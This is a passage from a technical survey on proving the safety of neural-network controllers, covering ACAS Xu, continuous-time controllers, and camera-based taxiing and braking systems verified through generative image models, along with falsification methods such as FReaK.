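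In their simulations, the collision rate on the hardest benchmark was 50 to 75 times higher when the intruder turned at a constant rate instead of flying straight. Other proposed variants add position errors, imprecise turns, delays of up to a quarter of a second, and a model of an F-16 fighter with 16 state variables per aircraft.

### Rounding as a route to certification

A proof about a rounded controller is most useful if the aircraft actually uses that controller, and Bak and Tran suggest doing so as a way to get neural networks certified. With rounding, a network behaves like a large lookup table. The method only has to run the network, so it works for networks of any size or type. It also avoids a known weakness of network verifiers, whose numerical errors can invalidate a proof. Bak and Tran expect the loss in performance from rounding to be small in most cases, but they did not measure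 it for ACAS Xu.

Bak's National Science Foundation project, which began in August 2023, develops this idea. It aims to replace an AI component with an approximation that performs about as well and is easier to verify. The project's poster limits the goal to controllers "with small numbers of inputs", because the number of grid combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 20 grid values per input, five inputs give 3.2 million combinations and ten give about 10 trillion. Sheikhi and Bak state the same restriction. Bak also plans to try set representations that need not be convex, which could reduce the splitting that star sets require when a few grid points drop out.

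### Other ways to remove the time limit or the rounding

Unlike most forward proofs, the backward proof covers an unlimited length of time, because the search ends only when no earlier states are left. VerSAILLE, the theorem-prover method for aircraft, also has no time limit, and it covers the network without rounding. Its proofs originally treated the network's arithmetic as exact, but in 2025 Samuel Teuber and colleagues extended the approach to the finite precision of real hardware.

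Going backwards without rounding is much harder because it requires working out which of infinitely many inputs could have produced a given command. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) do this with an optimisation solver. They encode the network and bounds on the plant's movement as constraints, then solve for the smallest and largest values of each state variable from which the next state could be unsafe. These values form a box around the possible earlier states. Repeating the calculation inside that box usually makes it smaller.

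FABRIC combines a few of these backward steps with a longer forward analysis. The system is safe if the forward sets contain no unsafe state and the last one doesn't overlap any backward set. For a simple car model with 50 time steps, this made safety proofs 4 to 7 times faster than forward analysis alone. Proofs were about 1.7 times faster for an aircraft attitude controller and about 3 times slower for the easy TORA benchmark. Akinwande and colleagues did not try ACAS Xu. Their combined proofs go back only two to five steps, while the collision with the slow intruder begins more than 150 decisions before the aircraft meet.

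## Controllers that act continuously or see through a camera

The proofs so far assume that the controller receives a few numbers, such as distances and speeds, and holds each command fixed for a control period. In 2024, Bak and his co-authors published one paper on controllers without a control period and another on controllers that read camera images. Both papers study a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera on its wing.

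### Why the usual method needs a control period

A controller usually performs better with a shorter control period because it can react to newer measurements. A shorter period also makes verification harder, since the controller makes more decisions in the same amount of time and each one adds error. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues consider the limiting case, a controller that changes its command continuously.

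Closed-loop verification usually alternates between analysing the network and analysing the plant, which requires the command to stay constant while the plant moves. Without a control period, the command depends on the state at every instant, so the equations of motion become ẋ = f(x, N(x)), which contain the whole network N. Reachability tools are not built for such equations, and network verifiers analyse single runs of a network rather than continuous motion.

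### Replacing the network with linear models

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replace the network with formulas that a reachability tool can handle. They divide the state space into 16,384 cells and give each cell its own linear model of the command:

u = Ax + b + w, with w between a lower and an upper bound.

The uncertain term w covers the difference between the linear model and the network. This is the same idea as replacing a single ReLU with a line plus an error term, applied to the whole network at once.

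Each model has to hold wherever the aircraft can go during one time step of the analysis, which may be outside the cell. Finding out where it can go, however, already requires a model. The algorithm gets around this by guessing a region and checking the guess afterwards:

1. It simulates the aircraft from random points in the cell for one time step, draws a box around the start and end points, and enlarges the box by a margin.
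2. It fits A and b to the network's outputs in this box by linear regression, and sets the bounds on w from the largest and smallest differences.
3. It uses CORA to compute all states the aircraft can pass through during the step, with the linear model in place of the network.
4. If any of these states lie outside the box, it enlarges the box and repeats the fit.
5. It records which cells the aircraft may be in at the end of the step.

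The replacement is sound if the bounds on w are correct throughout the box. To see why, suppose the real aircraft left the box during the step. The linear model would have covered its path until then, so CORA's computed states would also have reached the edge of the box and beyond, which the check in step 4 rules out.

The recorded transitions form a graph of cells. Searching it backwards from the unsafe cells finds every cell that might lead to them, and all other cells are safe for an unlimited time.

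### The taxiing aircraft

The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second. Its state consists of its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, which follow

ṗ = v sin θ and θ̇ = (v/L) tan φ,

where v is the speed, L = 5 metres is the distance between the front and back wheels, and φ is the steering angle. A network estimates p and θ from the image, and a fixed rule sets φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. In the analysis, another network generates the images, as explained below.

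ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to show that the aircraft stays on the runway. Their method verified this for 84% of the cells with the continuous controller. For comparison, they adapted the method to fixed control frequencies, and it verified 90% of the cells at 1 decision per second, 89% at 2, 76% at 10 and none at 100. They also showed that an aircraft starting within 9 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right heading ends up in a small area around the centre.

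The fixed-frequency version loses precision at every decision, so these figures don't mean that the aircraft is less safe with 100 decisions per second. That version passes the command to the plant as an interval, which drops the command's relation to the state, and rounds the result up to whole cells after each decision. The continuous version keeps the relation through the linear model, and its time step doesn't depend on how often the controller acts.

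The more serious problem is that most of the bounds on w remain unproven. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to confirm them with nnenum and α,β-CROWN, a leading network verifier. For about 80% of the cells, the tools ran out of time, even with a 12-hour limit for α,β-CROWN, or stopped with an error. Most of the remaining checks succeeded, but a few found outputs about 5% outside the bounds. Widening all the bounds by 10% reduced the verified share only from 84% to 83%, which suggests the result is robust, but the 84% figure is not yet proven.

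ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues suspect the tools failed because they were designed for properties of a network's outputs alone, whereas these checks compare the output with a linear function of the input. The format that verifiers shared at the time had a related limitation. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, and a new version released in 2026 was designed to fix this.

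Continuous control is also an idealisation. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that real controllers run at nearly regular intervals, and they leave this to future work. A proof for the continuous controller therefore doesn't cover a digital one, however fast it runs.

### Why nobody can write down the possible images

To verify a controller that reads numbers, one can specify a range for each number, but no similar description exists for camera images. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) give the example of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". Those images vary with the car, the weather and everything else on the road, and no formula describes them all. Allowing every combination of pixel values wouldn't help, because most combinations look like noise and the controller could do anything in response.

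Cai and colleagues build on a 2022 solution by Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer. They train a conditional generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, on real camera images labelled with the state in which each was taken. The generator produces an image from a state and a few numbers, called latent variables, that represent everything the state leaves out, such as lighting. This defines the set of possible images as those the generator can produce from the allowed states and latent variables.

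Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives a single network that takes the state and the latent variables and returns a command. For the taxiing aircraft, this network has only four inputs (p, θ and two latent variables), even though it produces an image as an intermediate step. Methods for controllers with numerical inputs then apply to it.

### Composition and unrolling

Katz and her colleagues verified the taxiing system by dividing the state space into the same 128 by 128 grid. For each cell, they computed an interval for the command and combined it with the interval for the state, which again allows combinations of state and command that never occur. They then rounded the result up to whole cells before the next step, which added more error.

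Cai and colleagues reduce the first error by composition, which means analysing the generator, the controller and the plant's movement together. They do this in one of two ways:

- **The plant as a network layer.** They add the equations of motion as a final layer, so that a verifier such as α,β-CROWN can bound the next state directly. This works for large networks but failed on the taxiing system. The verifier's first rough estimate of the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent becomes infinite.
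- **Star sets.** They use nnenum to compute the exact outputs of the network as star sets, then move these sets through a linearised plant with an added error term. This worked for taxiing, but it needs a moderately sized network with only ReLU functions.

They also unroll several control periods into one query to round less often. For two steps, they chain two copies of the generator, controller and plant, so the first copy's final state becomes the second copy's starting state. Each copy has its own latent variables, because the surroundings can change between images. The method rounds to cells only at the end of the chain, and it also runs the shorter queries to cover every step in between.

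From a single starting cell of the taxiing system, the earlier method found 55 cells that the aircraft might be in after two steps. Composition reduced this to 40, and unrolling two steps reduced it to 25. Cai and colleagues then let the aircraft start anywhere within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right heading. All three methods showed that it settles near the centre, but the final region had 661 cells with the earlier method, 383 with composition and 240 with two unrolled steps.

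This extra accuracy can decide whether a proof succeeds. When the cells were twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. When the controller was less thoroughly trained, the earlier method failed and both new ones succeeded.

### Emergency braking

The second test system is a car that must stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. Its state consists of its distance from the vehicle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 metres per second. Cai and colleagues divide this range of states into a grid of 10,000 cells. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 8 by 16 for taxiing. They tested a convolutional controller, the standard type for images, and one with transformer layers, each with a matching generator. They describe their work as the first reachability analysis of a closed loop with transformer layers.

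The table shows how many cells they proved safe. Some of the others are truly unsafe, because simulations starting there ended in a collision.

| Controller | Decisions per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional | 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
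| Convolutional | 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer | 10 | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

With 20 decisions per second, step-by-step analysis could not prove any cell safe, not even for a car almost 60 metres from the obstacle and barely moving. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres between decisions, but the cells are 60 centimetres long. A car at the edge of its cell can cross into the next one, so the analysis counts that whole cell as reachable. As this repeats at each step, the computed set grows until it reaches the obstacle.

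The number of cells proved safe depends almost entirely on the time between roundings. Verification proved 384 cells safe with two steps of 0.05 seconds and 390 with one step of 0.1 seconds. It proved 2,892 with two steps of 0.1 seconds and 2,859 with one step of 0.2 seconds. For this car, most of the benefit of unrolling comes from rounding less often, and a slower controller gives nearly the same benefit. In simulation, the slower controllers brake slightly worse, but they are much easier to verify.

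Unrolling takes a lot of computation. Two-step analysis of the taxiing system took about 3,955 machine-hours, compared with 51 for one step. For the convolutional braking controller at 10 decisions per second, three steps took 374 GPU-hours and one step took 125. Analyzing more than three steps was impractical. The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables, as it did for the rounded ACAS Xu controller.

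Composition has since become a standard way to use α,β-CROWN. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine a controller and plant in one computation graph and bound the next state step by step.

Composition turns a closed-loop problem into a query about one large network, so better network verifiers could help directly. Webbe and Bak wrote a new verifier, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second of 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, where Bak's older nnenum came eleventh. No published work appears to use vibecheck on closed-loop queries yet.

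### Generated images and the real camera

The main objection to this approach is that the proofs hold for the generator's images, while the aircraft or car will see real ones. If the generator never produces a wet runway or a strong shadow, the proof doesn't cover those conditions. Cai and colleagues accept this but argue that the approach still offers more than simulations and tests, because it covers every state in a cell and every image the generator can produce within the chosen limits.

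Those limits can be very narrow. The braking generators are designed for latent variables drawn from a standard normal distribution, but the proofs let each of the four vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw would put all four in that range about four times in a billion. So although the proofs cover a wide range of distances and speeds, they cover very little variation in the camera image at each distance. Cai and colleagues say that wider ranges will require more scalable methods.

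The taxiing study allows more variation, with two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8, but it simplifies the camera in other ways. Katz and her colleagues shrank the original 200 by 360 pixel colour images to tiny greyscale ones. They also replaced their first generator, which approximated the camera, with a smaller network trained to imitate it, and the proof covers only this smaller network.

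*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) avoids modelling images by assuming that the position and heading estimated from each image differ from the true values by no more than a fixed amount. It then checks the controller against the worst errors within that limit. The guarantee applies to a real camera as long as the estimation errors stay within the limit. Someone still has to show that they do for every image the camera might take, and a larger limit makes safety harder to prove.

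### Searching for failures

Even when a proof isn't feasible, a search can show that a controller is unsafe. In *Zero-One Attack* (2024), Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues found that small disturbances of the sensed state can seriously degrade a neural controller, even one trained to resist them, and that small shifts in when the controller runs make the damage worse. Such shifts are realistic because schedulers usually guarantee that a controller runs once per period, but not that its runs are evenly spaced. In *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (2024), Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues search for failures in systems that they can simulate but whose equations they don't know. They use a few simulations to fit a Koopman model, which approximates the system by linear equations in a larger set of variables. Because the model is linear, they can compute its reachable set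 and use a solver to find the run that breaks the safety rule by the most or, if none breaks it, the run that comes closest. They try that run on the original system and, if it doesn't break the rule there, use the new data to improve the model. This method took fewer simulations than any competing tool on 16 of 19 benchmarks.

*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which the resulting tool, FReaK, also did well on neural controllers. For a controller that positions a levitating magnet, FReaK needed two simulations on average to find a violation, while the other methods averaged between 39 and 367. For a steam condenser with a recurrent network, it found violations in all ten attempts, and no other tool with reported results found any when the input signals could take any piecewise continuous form.
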